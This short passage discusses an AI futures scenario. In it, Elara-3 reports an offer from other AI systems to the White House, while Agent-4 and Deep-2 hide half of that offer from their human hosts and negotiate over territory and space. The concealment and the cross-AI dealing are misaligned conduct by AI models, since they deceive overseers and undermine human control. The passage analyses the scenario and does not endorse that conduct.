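The people who do best in the AI Futures story have a patron that shares their aims. Elara-3 tells the White House about the other systems' offer, while Agent-4 and Deep-2 hide half of it from their hosts. According to the scenario, the advantages of an AI with human values are that it can tell the truth about itself and that people will support it, while a misaligned AI is freer to do harm and does not have to ask permission. Human support decides the outcome in the story because the Americans have far more computers, which let Elara-3 catch up.

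Elara-3 serves the United States and its allies, and it gives up three-quarters of space to avoid a war. In December 2027, people resisting Agent-4 in Iran or Pakistan would have seen the patron most likely to arm them make peace with Agent-4.
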